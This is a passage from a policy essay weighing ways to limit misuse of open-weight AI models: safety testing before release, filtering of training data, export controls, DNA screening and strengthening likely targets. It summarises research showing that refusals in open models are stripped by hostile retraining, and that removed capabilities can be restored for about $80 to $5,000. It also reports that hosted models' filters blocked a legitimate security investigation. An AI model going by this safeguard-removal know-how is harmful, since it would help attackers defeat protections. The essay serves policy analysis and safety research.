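| Romance fraud by an organised group | Yes | Very probably | Little, apart from evidence against those who stay |
| A fake sexual image of a classmate, by a teenager | Yes | Often not | A good deal, if the popular apps all refuse |
| Routine hacking by someone with little skill | Yes, since about spring 2026 | Uncertain | Something, if the model really does refuse |
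| Attacks that need the newest hacking skills, by a state agency | Not for the first few months | Yes, if it has no model of its own | Time for defenders |
| A pandemic pathogen, by a terrorist group | For some of the knowledge, but not for the materials or laboratory skill | Yes, if it is competent | A small reduction in the chance of an enormous harm |

So the argument is nearly right about the first row and wrong about the second, although the software needed for both is easy to get.

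### What people would lose without open weights

One way to keep the safeguards useful is to restrict the substitutes, but that would mean losing some of the benefits of open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, describes these benefits. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the letter's signatories.

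Perhaps the clearest benefit is privacy, because a hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send anyone its records. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) lists sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing as legitimate reasons to use open models. The letter's signatories add that open weights let small companies build on an advanced model without training one, and keep customers from being tied to a single provider.

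Researchers also need access to a model's weights to learn how it works and what it could do in the worst case. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that researchers discovered how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open models directly. That knowledge helps attackers too, but without it, developers would trust a weak safeguard.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the best-documented case of defenders needing an open model. The company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to trace the July intrusion, and many of them contained real attack commands. It first sent them to hosted models, but their filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running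 the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let the company do this work without asking anyone's permission.

Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. Vetted access could have been another solution, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme after the breach. Delangue replied that all defenders need such models, "not just a few selected ones". He has a point, because a small company under attack on a Saturday night can't wait for approval. But such a company may also lack the hardware or staff to run GLM-5.2.

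The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that many of the letter's signatories sell or host open models. The signatories also admit that nobody can recall released weights. Their claim that openness makes AI safer is the most doubtful part of the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts much of what they write about access and competition but thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more. He too has a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells only hosted models.

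### Extending safeguards to open-weight models

Amodei proposes requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempting weaker ones. The advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance whether open models are dangerous, because a tested model can be released with open weights only if it passes.

American policy was some way from this in the summer of 2026. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models didn't seem to cover open ones. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), officials were handling limits on Chinese models separately. The Decoder cites a report that they preferred to ban particular models. Amodei objects that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

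The main difficulty with any such duty is where developers are based. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An American or European law could keep them off local websites, but their developers could still publish the weights elsewhere. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and include China, and hopes for limited cooperation because China has its own reasons to fear biological attacks. Hedlin instead proposes that the United States develop safer open models. That might win over honest users and would reduce accidents, but an attacker would still choose a model that helps with the attack.

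Other critics object in principle. President Trump's adviser David Sacks and others have warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Kapoor and Narayanan fear that if the first restrictions fail to contain a capability, a government serious about containing it will have to license models, then restrict ordinary access to them, and perhaps control what researchers publish. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, which seems fair.

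Delayed release is a milder option. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines describes how this might work. A developer first gives vetted defenders access through an API, then lets the public use the model under monitoring. It may also host a service where customers can train the model further without holding the weights. It publishes the weights only if evidence from the earlier stages supports doing so. The company acknowledges that it hasn't yet decided what evidence should be enough. Waiting six months also does little for the public if a rival releases an equivalent model after two.

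Both proposals would work better if a developer could make an open model that stays safe no matter who uses it. The most promising method so far is filtering the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without biology documents that could help with weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats and about as well on everything else. The filtering also held up through 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, far more than other defences withstand. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information from another source.

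*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) makes the 10,000 steps look less impressive. It studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models of different sizes. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Filtering was selective and had more effect on larger models. However, retraining restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model, so the effect wasn't durable.

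Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of the earlier experiment at less than $100. Both figures assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model, which isn't true of many would-be terrorists. The cost also rises with the size of the model. If it rose in proportion, undoing the filter in a model a hundred times larger than the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost roughly $5,000, but it may well rise faster. Five thousand dollars would still be cheap for an organised group, which could then share the resulting model.

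Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. Much dangerous biology consists of particular experimental findings, which a developer can leave out of the training data. But skill at attacking software is hard to separate from skill at writing and repairing it, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. Some researchers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release and keep the complete version for vetted users.

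Safeguards that developers add after training have done worse. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, including five that other researchers had hardened. It tried nine kinds of modification on each model and counted only those that left the model's general abilities largely intact. After the modification that worked best against it, every model scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it answered harmful requests. The defences' inventors had often reported much better results, which shows why outsiders should test such claims.

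The study is narrower than the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* suggests. The 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters, about a hundredth of GLM-5.3's size, though the team also ran some tests on models of up to 70 billion. The study examined refusals rather than filtered training data. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, called the results "sobering" but still considers open models essential to research and accountability.

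On this evidence, a developer can make an open-weight model harder for a novice to misuse but can't count on stopping a competent group. That protection is worth adding to unreleased models, but it does nothing about the copies of GLM-5.3 already on people's computers.

### Controlling a step with fewer substitutes

Supporters of the second policy accept that they can't control published weights and look for something else the attacker or the model's developer needs. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Amodei proposes two: advanced chips and distillation, or copying from hosted models. He argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation keeps Chinese developers within months of the leaders. If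 he is right, controlling both would lengthen the lag for every attacker without any rule about open weights.

Toner argues that the answer depends on what the control is for. A government can try to limit who trains the most advanced models at any given time, or it can try to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from spreading. Chip controls may serve the first purpose, because the leading developers need enormous computing clusters, but they serve the second poorly, because the computing needed for a fixed ability keeps falling. She asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

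Screening DNA orders avoids the problem of substitutes, since attackers need physical material however good their software is. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions on models, support such screening because it helps whether or not AI contributed to the threat. For fraud, the equivalent place to intervene is the payment. For malicious phone apps it may be the app store, and Uren reports a plan to require verified developer accounts on Google Play and six other stores from September 2026. Each control covers one kind of harm and needs its own law, inspectors and budget. For some harms, including fake images and propaganda, it's hard to think of any step that requires something scarce.

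### Strengthening the targets

The third policy is to assume that attackers will get the models and to prepare their potential victims. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues called for this in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), two years before GLM-5.3, arguing that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, had also advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them, while keeping the option to restrict some later. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, expects the result to resemble fraud prevention more than arms control.

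NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, is the most prominent official call for stronger defences. The heads of the five countries' agencies warned that AI would soon transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They urged leaders of organisations to take five steps:

- Disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed.
- Install security updates faster.
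- Replace software that its maker no longer supports.
- Limit and verify who can log in.
- Rehearse the response to a breach.

The agencies say that none of their advice is new. All of it works against any attacker, whichever model they use. Uren's reading goes beyond the text of the statement, which doesn't mention open weights or whether governments should restrict them. A person could follow all the agencies' advice and still support safeguards on hosted models.

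The policy has some historical support. Kapoor and Narayanan point to automated tools that have long found software flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. The early internet is a less reassuring example, because teenagers brought down leading shopping sites before defences improved. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth either.

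Henry Papadatos of SaferAI raises the most practical objection, which is speed. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The Five Eyes statement is also only advice, and it provides no money for a hospital that can't afford to replace an old scanner. Kapoor and Narayanan blame governments for much of the neglect, because paying for thousands of local improvements is harder than giving orders to a few AI companies.

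Safeguards on models can give slower organisations time to catch up, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". She supports keeping the newest models private for a while to make the buffer longer, so in her account the first and third policies complement each other. She also warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly.

Some targets are hard to strengthen. Amodei worries that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and treatments would take years in the best case. Protective equipment and better disease monitoring would help, but they wouldn't remove people's biological vulnerability. On a smaller scale, a girl whose classmate tries to make a fake sexual image of her can't protect herself by updating software. She depends on the popular apps refusing his request and, if they don't, on websites removing the picture.
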